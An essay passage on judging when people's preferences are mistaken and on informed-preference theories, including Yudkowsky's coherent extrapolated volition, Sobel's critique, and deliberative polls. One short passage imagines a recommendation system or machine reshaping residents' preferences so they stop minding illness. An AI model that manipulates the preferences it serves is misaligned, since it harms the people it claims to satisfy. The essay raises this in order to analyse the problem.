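Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, ran this test on light bulbs. Incandescent bulbs are cheap to buy but use far more electricity than compact fluorescent bulbs, and governments have restricted them partly because buyers may overlook the running costs. In an online experiment, about 1,500 American adults, each with $10 to spend, chose between the two kinds of bulb at a series of prices, knowing that one of their choices would be carried out. A random group then learned that 8,000 hours of light would cost about $56 with incandescents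 and $16 with a fluorescent, while a control group got unrelated information. Everyone then chose again. Learning the costs raised what people would pay for the fluorescent by a little over $2 on average, and its share of purchases at normal shop prices by about 12 percentage points.

So some buyers had been making a mistake. But many others still chose the incandescent after reading that it would cost them $40 more, perhaps because they disliked fluorescent light. Allcott and Taubinsky concluded that a moderate subsidy for fluorescents might make people better off, but that ignorance and inattention alone did not justify a ban on incandescents. When they gave similar information to roughly 1,000 shoppers in four stores, they found no clear effect on purchases, so the online result may overstate how many real purchases are mistakes.

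This test fails with people who don't trust whoever tells them the facts. If the town council announces that the chance of poison is 80% and the sixty still want the well open, they may not believe the council. It is better to ask what they would want *if* the chance were 80%, since they can answer that without accepting the council's figure. A resident who would then close the well disagrees with the council about the facts, while one who would still keep it open has different values.

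People can also change their minds without having been wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational. When the experimenters argued for one answer, some participants switched. They may have noticed an error or given in to an expert.

### Regret

Fred will open box A and wish he had chosen B. Regret is useful evidence of a mistake because people judge the choice by their own standards, but it can also come from bad luck. If the town closes the well and the water later turns out to have been safe, many residents will regret the decision, even though it was sensible given an 80% chance of poison. To separate mistakes from bad luck, we can ask people whether they would have chosen differently on the best evidence available at the time.

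A lack of regret doesn't prove much either. Someone who takes the wrong job because she misread the advertisement made a mistake when she applied, even if she grows to like the job and after ten years can't sincerely wish she had done anything else.

### Changing the wording

If a person's answer depends on how we ask the question, it is hard to treat either answer as a settled value. A resident might oppose closing the well when told the water has a one-in-five chance of being safe, but support closing it when the same fact is stated as a four-in-five chance that the water is poisoned. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which even the order of the questions affected how people described their own values.

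But someone can reverse her choice without making any mistake. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who cares about two things and has no fixed way to trade one against the other. A resident might care about both her health and her family's tradition of drinking from the well. Closing the well would be better for her health but worse for the tradition, so she has no overall preference. If forced to choose, she may put health first on Monday and tradition first on Friday. Benavoli and colleagues show that her choices will look roughly like those of a person who has a single clear preference but makes random errors. Yet if one option were better for both her health and the tradition, she would choose it every time.

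The remedy is to let people say they can't choose. Benavoli and colleagues complain that developers who train AI systems on human preferences generally don't allow this, and so record difficult choices as errors.

A consistent answer can be wrong too. Fred will ask for box A however we phrase the question.

### Paying to be bound

People sometimes limit their own options in advance, for instance by giving their cigarettes to a friend. This suggests that they regard some of their future choices as mistakes.

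In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song looked for this kind of evidence in phone use. In spring 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which totalled about two and a half hours a day. The researchers let a random group set themselves daily time limits that took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but they reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up about $4 on average for three weeks' access to the limits.

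The researchers also paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during those weeks and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, which suggests that people used the apps partly out of habit. Using a model of habit and temptation, the researchers estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of the time people spent on these apps, or about 48 minutes a day.

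That estimate depends on trusting the limit a person sets in the morning over her choice to keep scrolling at night. The data would also fit someone who really enjoys her evenings online and feels guilty in the morning because she has read that phones are bad for her. This is the identification problem again, now applied to one person's wishes at two times. How much weight the later wish should get is part of the wider question of short-sighted preferences.

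A woman with anorexia who padlocks her food cupboard is also binding herself, but few people would conclude that her wish to eat is the mistake. The test also misses people who don't know they have a problem, since they see no reason to pay for a limit. The phone study found signs of this in its participants, who were partly unaware of how weak their self-control would be.

### Preferences formed by deprivation

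Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines the low expectations of deprived people more closely. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour, which Elster calls an *adaptive preference*. The fox stops wanting what he can't have without noticing why, which is different from deliberately training oneself to want less. A project that only tried to satisfy preferences could succeed by keeping everyone's hopes low.

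Martha Nussbaum (2000), in *Women and Human Development*, describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to think about it. Before then, they might have shown no regret and given the same answers however the questions were worded, so the earlier tests could easily have missed them. Nussbaum argues that we should judge people's situations by what they are actually able to do and be, using a list that includes bodily health, education and political participation.

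Serene Khader (2011), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, warns against assuming that deprived people don't know what they want. A woman who eats last and least may want more food but depend on the goodwill of a husband's family she can't afford to leave. She has judged her options correctly but needs better ones. Khader reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up if conditions improved and she had a chance to reconsider. A helper can therefore try improving the person's options and see what she then chooses.

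The test goes wrong when observers use it to dismiss anyone whose contentment surprises them. Elizabeth Barnes (2009) makes this point in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* about disabled people who say they are glad to be as they are. Anyone who calls this an adaptive preference has already assumed that disability makes life worse, which these people deny. Comfortable people's preferences also adapt to their surroundings, so a preference is not a mistake just because circumstances shaped it.

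### Discarding choices made in error

*Beyond Revealed Preference*, by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), gives economists a systematic way to use this kind of evidence. Economists have traditionally judged what is good for people by what they choose, but this gives no clear answer when people choose differently in different circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from conditions that shouldn't affect how good the options are, such as the order in which they appear. They count option *x* as unambiguously better than *y* for a person if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If she sometimes chooses each, the method may leave them unranked.

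Suppose a cafeteria customer picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. Her choices don't show which is better for her. But if a record of her eye movements shows that she never saw the fruit when the cake was at the front, Bernheim and Rangel would discard her choice of cake, because she misunderstood what was on offer. Fruit would then rank above cake.

Their own example is an American visitor to London who looks left and steps into the road in front of a car coming from the right. Nobody would conclude that he wanted the car to hit him. The evidence of his mistake comes from outside the choice, for instance from where he looked. The method still needs the normative assumption that people want to choose between the options as they really are, but this is modest, and both the visitor and Fred would surely accept it.

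### The objection that there is no rational agent inside

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that behavioural welfare economics rests on a false picture of people. In this picture, each person has an inner rational agent with settled preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that causes errors. The economist removes those errors to find out what the inner agent wants. According to the paper, psychology gives us no reason to believe in such an agent.

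The cafeteria customer might see both the cake and the fruit and still take whichever is at the front. If she had perfect attention, memory and self-control, she would know everything about both foods, but those abilities wouldn't determine which one she wanted. Her desire may simply depend on the display, in which case there is no error to remove and no hidden preference to find. In work on AI, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values rather than starting with a finished set.

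Daniel Hausman (2016) replies in *On the Econ Within* that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner agent. We can say that Fred is wrong about the boxes without supposing that he has a complete ranking of everything. Bernheim (2021), in *In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, also denies that his approach requires hidden true preferences. His method allows for people who make up their minds on the spot, as long as we can show when they have misunderstood their options. If the customer understood what was on offer and her choices still conflict, the method leaves cake and fruit unranked.

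This is a good reply for mistakes of fact, but it doesn't cover everything economists call a mistake. Someone scrolling through her phone at midnight may fully understand what it offers, so we can't discard her choice on the grounds that she misunderstood it. To count that time as an error, we have to assume that her morning plan expresses what she really wants, the sort of assumption Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reject.

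### A procedure for doubtful cases

A project that has to decide whether someone is mistaken could proceed as follows:

1. Write down at least two explanations for the choice, one that involves a mistake and one that does not.
2. Ask the person what they hope to get, and what they would want if the disputed fact were different.
3. Offer the evidence through someone they trust, give them time, and ask again in other words. Let them answer that they can't choose.
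4. Look for limits they have set on themselves, and for regret about the decision as well as the result.
5. If they have poor options, improve the options before judging the preference.
6. Call the choice a mistake only if you can say what the mistake is and the person's own aims make it one. Otherwise, treat it as an expression of their values.

In the town, suppose 45 of the sixty say they would close the well if the chance of poison really were 80%. Those 45 dispute the evidence, so a test by a trusted laboratory might do more good than another debate. The other 15 may have different values, and more test results probably won't change their minds.

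This procedure will sometimes treat values as mistakes, especially with people who defer to experts or who are content with lives the observers would hate. The observers' judgements also depend on their backgrounds. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so it would help to have observers from several backgrounds.

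The procedure will also treat some mistakes as values, most likely when people trust no source of information, don't recognise their own lack of self-control, or have never had a better option. Step 6 makes this error more common. That is probably acceptable for Fred, who will lose a diamond and can choose more carefully next time, but it is harder to accept for the well, where the same error could poison a hundred people.

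## Working out what people would want if they were better informed

Once a helper has concluded that Fred is mistaken about the boxes, the helper can easily work out what Fred would want if he knew better, because he lacks one fact and learning it would change one decision. People with false beliefs about their health, their work or their government usually lack many facts, and learning them all could change what they care about as well as what they choose. Anyone who wants to act on informed preferences has to specify how much an imagined person may learn and change before her preferences are no longer a guide to what the real person would want.

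### Three theories of informed preference

In a post on LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 trace the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered the view that a man's future good is whatever he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the results of every action open to him. Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that the view is appealing partly because it makes a person's good depend on her own motives, which accounts for her interest in her own good.

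A person's present motives can mislead her, though. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. People also fail to want things they would enjoy, such as a fruit they have never tasted. Theories of informed preference are meant to correct both errors while still taking the standard from the person herself.

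Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed that "good" should mean rational to desire, and that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that the patient repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the information that could affect the desire. He may draw on logic, public evidence and the accepted science of his day, but nobody tells him what to value. A smoker might picture his own lungs every time he reached for a cigarette. By Brandt's definition, his wish to smoke would be rational if it survived this and irrational if it faded. Loeb objected that relying on current science makes a person's good depend on when she lives. If nobody had yet discovered what was wrong with the town's water, the wish to drink it would pass the test.

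In 1982 the economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, proposed that utilitarians should add up the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

Both definitions have trouble with needs that come from ignorance itself. Muehlhauser and crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film. She ought to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know. Peter Railton (1986) solved this by asking what the informed version would want the real person to want. In one of his examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and longs for milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who understood this would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information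 Accounts of the Good*, calls such theories *Ideal Advisor* views.

Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that my adviser cannot reasonably want me to have a desire that I have no rational way of acquiring, so its advice is limited by what it could reliably convey to me. This limit matters to any project that relies on knowledge that can't be explained convincingly.

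Real projects also lack full information. A fully informed resident of the town would know whether the well was poisoned, but the town knows only the probability. Doing whatever informed people would most probably want goes wrong when the stakes are uneven. Suppose the chance of poison were 20% instead of 80%. Fully informed residents would then probably want the well open, since the water would probably be safe. Yet leaving it open would make each resident 2 units worse off on average, while closing it would make them 1 unit worse off. The people running the project have to weigh each thing that residents might turn out to want by how likely it is and how much it would matter to them.

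### Laundering preferences

In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), Robert Goodin argues that a government can disregard some of people's preferences without disrespecting them, because people do the same with their own. A smoker may wish he had no desire to smoke. A man who hopes a new road will ruin his neighbour will mention only traffic when he argues for it in public. Goodin separates filters on what goes into a decision, such as a rule against counting malice, from filters on what comes out, such as a constitutional right that no majority can override. Harsanyi filtered what goes in when he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the utilitarian sum.

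Laundering preferences takes more than supplying information, because a sadist may already know all the facts, and someone still has to decide that his preference shouldn't count. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a ranking of options contains nothing that could settle such questions or even define "full information", so anyone who launders preferences has to bring in judgements about human flourishing from outside. They also criticise laundering because it can only remove bad preferences and reveals little about what people value or why.

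They are right that some outside judgement is unavoidable, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards also suggests. But some judgements rest on much stronger assumptions than others. Correcting Fred's belief about the boxes requires assuming only that he wants a box for what is in it, while discounting a voter's malice requires a view about what people owe each other.

### The four steps of extrapolation

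Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) changes the imagined person further than Brandt or Harsanyi did. Yudkowsky describes the extrapolation in four phrases.

Fred would switch from box A to box B if he *knew more*. In Yudkowsky's later summary, a friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade, and you bring that because you think he would ask for it if he knew there was no orange juice.

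*Thought faster* covers thinking longer and better, including hearing more arguments. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might drop the idea after a long talk about how revenge affects a civilisation over time, even if he learned nothing new about the Capulets.

The step *were more the people we wished we were* goes furthest beyond correcting mistakes. In another version of the story about Steve, Fred decides to kill him and says it is because Steve hurts people. A machine that can read Fred's mind finds that this is a rationalisation and that Fred actually hates Steve. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to be someone who hates nobody. When the machine reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the modelled Fred gives up the plan and is horrified by it. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The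 machine favours one of Fred's desires over another because of Fred's own wish about what sort of person to be, so this step would not reduce his hatred if he were proud of it.

*Had grown up farther together* means that the machine should model people influencing one another, since nobody forms their values alone. Yudkowsky hopes this will capture the social forces that make people kinder. Some social forces make people worse, and he thinks the extrapolation might leave those out, for instance by not searching for the most appealing trash television. He also proposes that the machine should check whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it works out what Fred wants, so that Fred's desires are filtered by his own rules.

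The later summary pairs self-knowledge with some self-control and calls the combination *reflectivity*. A man campaigning to outlaw green shoes might think he is acting from goodness. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he might notice how bitter he is towards people who wear green shoes and give up the campaign. Yudkowsky admits that adding self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control the others.

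### Spread, muddle and distance

Nobody could predict all of this with certainty, so Yudkowsky wanted the machine to track how reliable each extrapolation was. He suggested three rough measures, which he called ad hoc.

*Spread* is how unpredictable a volition is. You might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can know or compute. Extrapolating a person's wish to be better can reduce spread. For example, she might be unable to choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but would certainly move to Australia if she were nicer. It can also increase spread if she is unsure what sort of person to become and thousands of later choices depend on it.

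*Muddle* is self-contradiction. Your volition about bananas is muddled if you would not want a banana once you had it, but would complain indignantly if you didn't have one.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now, and how firm the steps towards it were. Fred's actual decision is at distance zero.

| Distance | How the present person would react | Fred's case |
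|---|---|---|
| Short | He would readily agree once someone explained it. | He wants box B, because the diamond is in it. |
| Medium | He would need a long education, and then find it obvious. | He does not want Steve dead. |
| Long | He would find it incomprehensible. | He wants a powerful AI to run a particular piece of code. |

In the last case, Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. The answer has great distance because Fred would have to study for years and answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. It also has high spread because different possible Freds would end up writing different programs. Some of Fred's present wishes still apply to the machine. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips.

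### Why a veto is easier than a demand

The 2004 proposal builds in this difference between what Fred could choose and what he could reject. As distance, spread and muddle increase, a volition's power to make something happen falls faster than its power to prevent something. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our extremely distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

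When there are many possible futures, it makes sense to require less agreement to rule out a narrow set of them than to steer towards one, because steering closes off nearly all the others. If people's volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine is supposed to suspend the question, call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

The rule helps less when there are only two options. The town's well will be either open or closed, so vetoing its closure amounts to demanding that it stay open. If each side can block the other, nothing changes, and people keep drinking the water. Favoring vetoes guards against a machine with strange ideas, but it also tends to leave existing dangers in place.

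### What Yudkowsky changed

Yudkowsky was already revising these rules in the essay itself. He predicted in the introduction that an unexpected insight would make the essay obsolete in late June 2004, then added in a note that this took only two days. He decided that he had confused CEV as a permanent arrangement for people to live under with CEV as a starting procedure for finding out what arrangement humanity wants. The rules about influence suited a permanent arrangement, but in a starting procedure they might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace, because a rule requiring compromise is difficult to abolish if people must compromise on abolishing it. So he made the rules optional, and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

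Yudkowsky kept it, but the later summary does not use the terms "spread", "muddle" or "distance". He also came to think that CEV was far too difficult for anyone's first powerful AI, and suggested that a project might agree on it as a target for the second one.

### When preferences do not fit together

In the summary, the AI does not settle disagreements among extrapolated people. If they all want to avoid death by paperclip machine but differ over pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the deaths and let people choose their own pizza. If the method found no agreement even about the paperclip machine, Yudkowsky would suspect the method. But he warns against trying a dozen definitions of CEV until one gives acceptable results, because the one that passed would probably still have hidden flaws.

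A single person's preferences can fail to fit together too. Suppose a woman prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experimenters can produce circles like this by making each pair of options draw attention to a different quality. No ranking of the three toppings matches all her choices, but Yudkowsky lists several ways to help her:

- Offer all three together and give her the one she picks.
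- Find out which she would enjoy most and offer her that.
- Let her choose for herself, and make sure that none of the pizza is poisonous.
- Work out what she would ask for after learning about circular preferences. If that depends heavily on how someone explains the idea, go back to one of the other answers.

He thinks it would be less helpful to turn her away for being inconsistent, to give her green peppers because the helper likes them, or to give a vegetarian pepperoni because she would enjoy the taste. The four acceptable methods might still produce different pizzas, and the list gives no way to choose between them. That hardly matters with pizza, but if she had circular preferences among three medical treatments, the helper's choice of method could determine which one she got. Asking her to pick a treatment would at least leave that decision to her.

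### Whether anyone could compare all the lives open to them

The best-known attack on informed preferences is Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), which calls the approach unworkable. Sobel starts from the claims that some lives can be judged properly only by living them, and that living one can make a person unable to experience another as it really is. For example, an Amish farmer who knows little of other ways to live experiences his life in a way that someone who remembers many other lives cannot.

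An adviser who lived all the possible lives in turn would therefore carry her memories of the earlier ones into the later ones. Giving her amnesia after each life and returning all the memories at the end could prevent this, but remembering a life from the outside may be quite unlike living it, and the process might drive her mad. Her opinion would also depend on when someone asked her, and no moment is obviously the right one. Finally, an adviser used to an ideal existence might see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that that self would be better off dead.

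Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply that a definition of a person's good has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, but CEV only has to find out what people value accurately enough to get a decent result, which it can do without amnesia. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, starting from different times and developing in different directions, and letting a parliament of them vote and trade. No version would have to live every life. The parliament could still misjudge lives that no member had lived, and someone would have to keep the mad versions from winning the vote. Muehlhauser and crazy88 leave the "better off dead" problem open. One reader of Yudkowsky's summary proposed giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the real person could eventually acquire, so that she would see her former self as misinformed, a condition that can be corrected.

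*Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post in which the writer gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument, identifies its main premise as the claim that the adviser must never err. No method of moral judgement meets that standard. Some comparisons are also easy to make without living through both options. A reader points out, for example, that a day spent with a good book is better than a day spent being beaten up by angry baboons.

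Sobel's deeper objection, quoted in Murphy (1999), is that the limitations full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value." A person with unlimited time and memory might not care about anything in the way we do. This is a reason not to give the adviser full information, but not a reason to avoid telling Fred where the diamond is. Murphy notes that a theory requiring more modest information might escape the objection.

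### Why the altered person should speak for the real one

Even if we could produce a single fully informed version of each person to advise her, Rosati asks why she should listen. Absorbing the experience of many lives would change someone's character as well as her beliefs, and if the adviser has become a stranger, the adviser's wishes seem to have no more authority than any other stranger's. Velleman raised a related difficulty for Brandt. We can represent the same fact in words, in pictures or as a story, and each may affect our desires differently, so an instruction to represent the facts vividly does not produce a single answer.

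David Enoch, whom a reader quotes in the comments on *Against utilitarianism*, doubts that these theories can justify improving the person. We check that a watch has a good battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and we would not have this reason to check the battery. Likewise, if our attitudes make things good for us, it is unclear why improved attitudes should do it better than the ones we have. Some defenders of extrapolation do claim that value depends on attitudes in this way. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* says that a question about what is right, so far as it means anything, is a question about the result of extrapolating our own decision-making.

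The best reply to Enoch is that a desire is for something, and the person can be wrong about what that thing is like. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, and if she were better informed, she would see the one she would get. This is roughly Sobel's later defence of the approach he had criticised fifteen years earlier. It also suggests an answer to Rosati. An informed version of Fred has authority over his choice of box because the real Fred, shown the inside of both boxes, would accept the correction as serving an aim he already has. The further the adviser moves from anything the real person could recognise as serving his aims, the less authority she has. Yudkowsky's measure of distance reflects the same idea, and he accepts an even tighter limit for people who want to help their friends.

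### Whether reflection leads to one place

Even someone who trusts reflection has to decide which process of reflection to trust. Joe Carlsmith has long favoured the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of her would value, but he doubts that it can give a single authoritative answer. He imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An ideal self who had read the novel would say it opened her eyes, while one who hadn't would call it a kind of brainwashing. The order in which she reads things might also matter, so two versions of her who learned the same facts could end up with different values.

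If a person's present self chooses the method of reflection, nothing could show that this choice was a mistake. Leaving the choice to her improved self requires first deciding how to improve her. Giving her more time to think does not end the regress, because wherever she stops, she might have reached a different conclusion with more time.

One response is to hope that the routes converge and to accept some vagueness where they don't. Carlsmith finds it plausible that hardly any of his possible ideal selves would want to torture cats or devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can treat those as mistakes without knowing which self is the true one. CEV relies on similar reasoning, since it leaves options open where people's futures diverge. Carlsmith concludes that ideal selves are best thought of as advisers, and that the real person must still decide whom to listen to. People with settled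 convictions who defer to an untested process of reflection also risk losing something they think worth defending. A project can therefore use extrapolation much more safely to find outcomes to avoid than to choose one to pursue.

### Preferences that the system itself changes

These theories mostly start from a person's values and assume they stay fixed while someone works out their implications. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that people's values change. After choosing between two things, people often come to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less, particularly if they had no strong preference before. Hunger and poverty shift choices towards immediate relief.

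A recommendation system or a chatbot that talks to someone every day will therefore help form the preferences it is meant to satisfy. A machine built only to satisfy the town's residents could leave the well as it is and gradually teach them not to mind being ill.

Judging the system by what people would have wanted if it had never influenced them would catch the machine in the town, but this standard becomes strange over longer periods. Yudkowsky points out that we can't just ask an AI what civilisation will think in a thousand years, because the AI will affect the answer. We can't safely ask what people would have thought without the AI either, because by then they might have altered their own brains and accidentally left themselves in a state of bliss. In 2004 he was still working on a version of this problem, in which CEV would look ahead to what future people will value while its own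 decisions shaped those people.

Kanwal and Tran would stop treating people's preferences as a fixed target and instead judge how they change. They would accept an AI's influence if people's values stay coherent, rest on accurate beliefs and win their approval on reflection, and if the process limits manipulation and leaves people with more power to act. This is more realistic, but the difficulty is now that someone has to decide what counts as manipulation. Researchers who use questionnaires also shape preferences, since the wording of a question can partly create the answer.

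### Simulating an informed public

Political scientists have tried to estimate what the public would think if it knew more, though nobody can extrapolate a whole population's volition. In one method, researchers use ordinary surveys to measure how much each person knows about politics and to record characteristics such as age, income, race and religion. They then compare the opinions of well-informed and badly informed people with the same characteristics, and use the differences to predict what everyone would say if they were well informed.

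Suppose the town surveys its hundred residents, and these are the numbers who want the well closed:

| | Well informed | Less informed |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 18 of 20 | 9 of 30 |
| Others | 8 of 10 | 5 of 40 |

In all, 40 residents want the well closed. Among the well informed, 90% of parents and 80% of the others want this. If we apply those rates to all 50 parents and all 50 others, 45 parents and 40 others would want it closed, so a fully informed town would favor closing it by 85 to 15.

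In *Uninformed Votes*, Larry Bartels (1996) used a statistical model to estimate how Americans would have voted in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been fully informed. He based the estimates on interviewers' ratings of how well informed each voter was. An individual's probability of voting for a given candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about 10 percentage points on average. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better, either of which could decide a close election.

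Scott Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the same idea to opinions about policy. He found that low and unequal knowledge can significantly distort the results of opinion surveys. The public appeared more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it did when he simulated a better-informed public.

The method assumes that a badly informed person would, if informed, think like well-informed people who match her on the traits a survey recorded. But they may differ from her in other ways. In the town, the well-informed parents might also be the ones who own cars and can easily fetch water from elsewhere, so closing the well would inconvenience them less. Matthew Levendusky (2011), in *Rethinking the Role of Political Information*, argued that such hidden differences had led earlier researchers to overestimate the effect of information,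 and found much smaller effects when he allowed for them.

General knowledge of politics is also a poor substitute for the facts that bear on a decision. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Martin Gilens (2001) gave randomly chosen survey respondents specific facts, such as how little of the federal budget went on foreign aid. The facts changed people's views on policy, most of all among those who already knew a lot about politics. So people who count as fully informed in these models can lack facts that would change their minds. The simulations are reasonable evidence that an informed public would want different things from an ignorant one. They are weak evidence of what an informed public would want on any particular question, and they can't show what any individual would want.

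### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll*, which informs real people instead of simulating informed ones. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, then invite the same people to spend a weekend discussing the subject. Participants receive briefing papers that advocates on different sides have checked for balance. They talk in small groups with trained moderators, without being asked to reach agreement, and put questions to competing experts and politicians. Finally, they answer the original survey again in private.

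In *Considered Opinions* (2002), Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Roger Jowell report on the first of these, which took place in Manchester in 1994 and dealt with crime. Of 869 people interviewed, 301 attended. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. Sampling error in a group of that size is about 6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 19.

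Later polls found shifts as large or larger. Across eight polls that Texas electricity companies commissioned in the late 1990s, the average share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 meeting of more than 500 American voters. A control group answered the same questions but stayed at home. Among Republicans who attended, support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%.

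These shifts are much bigger than those in the simulations, partly because a weekend of deliberation does more than supply facts. In Yudkowsky's terms, the participants know more, think for longer and grow up a little farther together. That makes the polls a closer model of extrapolation, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. A control group shows that the weekend changed people's minds, but not whether the cause was the briefing papers, the arguments, meeting people unlike themselves or a wish to seem reasonable in company. If that wish caused much of the change, the second survey measures it as well as informed preferences. The organisers also choose the topics, the experts and the wording of the papers, and different choices might have moved opinion differently. Only about a third of those interviewed for the Manchester poll came, so the results may not hold for people who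 would not spend a weekend discussing crime.

In October 1999, participants in a deliberative poll in Canberra discussed whether Australia should become a republic with a president appointed by parliament. By the end, nearly three-quarters of them supported the change. Two weeks later the country voted on the same proposal, and 55% rejected it. The participants had studied the proposal more closely than most voters, but they had also spent a weekend in the old parliament building listening to politicians, which may make people think better of a president chosen by politicians.

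## Weighing short-sighted preferences about the long run

A person can know all the facts about a distant harm and still care little about it. Suppose the water in the town's well is safe today, but chemicals from an old factory will reach it unless the residents pay to clean up the site. Some residents accept this and vote against the clean-up anyway, because the harm is in the future. Whether they are making a mistake depends on who will suffer the harm and on what they think of their own impatience.

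### Impatience and indifference

If the chemicals will arrive in ten years, a resident who votes against the clean-up may fall ill herself. Perhaps she plans every year to pay for it the next year, then puts it off again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes choices like these as serving a person's "large-scale, ongoing concerns" badly. Her choices are plainly a mistake by the standard of her own plans, like those of people who pay to limit their phone use. The exception is someone who changes so much over the years that she has no lasting concerns.

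Her neighbour is just as impatient, but his impatience is steady and he is content with it. He would rather have ten cheaper years and then be ill, and once ill he says he would do the same again. Some philosophers think a rational person would care equally about every part of his life, but the neighbour has heard their argument and rejects it. A helper can make sure he understands what the illness is like, but after that the helper has little reason to call his preference a mistake.

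If the chemicals will take 150 years to arrive, nobody now alive will drink them, so a resident who votes no because she doesn't care about people not yet born isn't neglecting her own good. She may be selfish, but appealing to her interests won't show her that she is wrong.

### What a discount rate measures

Economists describe impatience with a *discount rate*. Someone with a rate of 5% a year values a benefit that comes next year at 1/1.05, or about 95%, of the same benefit now. That fraction is her *discount factor*, and she multiplies by it again for each further year of delay. If the rate is constant, the choice between two benefits a day apart doesn't depend on how far away they are, so anyone who prefers $10 today to $15 tomorrow will also prefer $10 in 100 days to $15 in 101 days. The resident who keeps putting off the clean-up does not discount at a constant rate, because she is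 patient about next year but becomes impatient when it comes.

*Pure time preference* means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. Governments also discount for other reasons. There is some chance that nobody will be alive to benefit, and people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. The simple Ramsey Rule, a formula that economists often use, combines growing wealth with pure time preference:

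discount rate for money = pure time preference + (*η* × growth in consumption)

Here *η* measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. If *η* is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the rule gives a discount rate of 2% even when pure time preference is zero. A government can therefore discount future money while counting future people's welfare in full.

### Whether governments should share their citizens' impatience

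The economist A. C. Pigou wrote in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so that future pleasures look smaller to us than they will be. Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed the habit on weak imagination. If they are right, a government that adopts its citizens' pure time preference copies a defect in their thinking. Their diagnosis fits people who would care more about the future if they pictured it better, but not the contented neighbour, who may imagine his illness vividly and still prefer to have it later.

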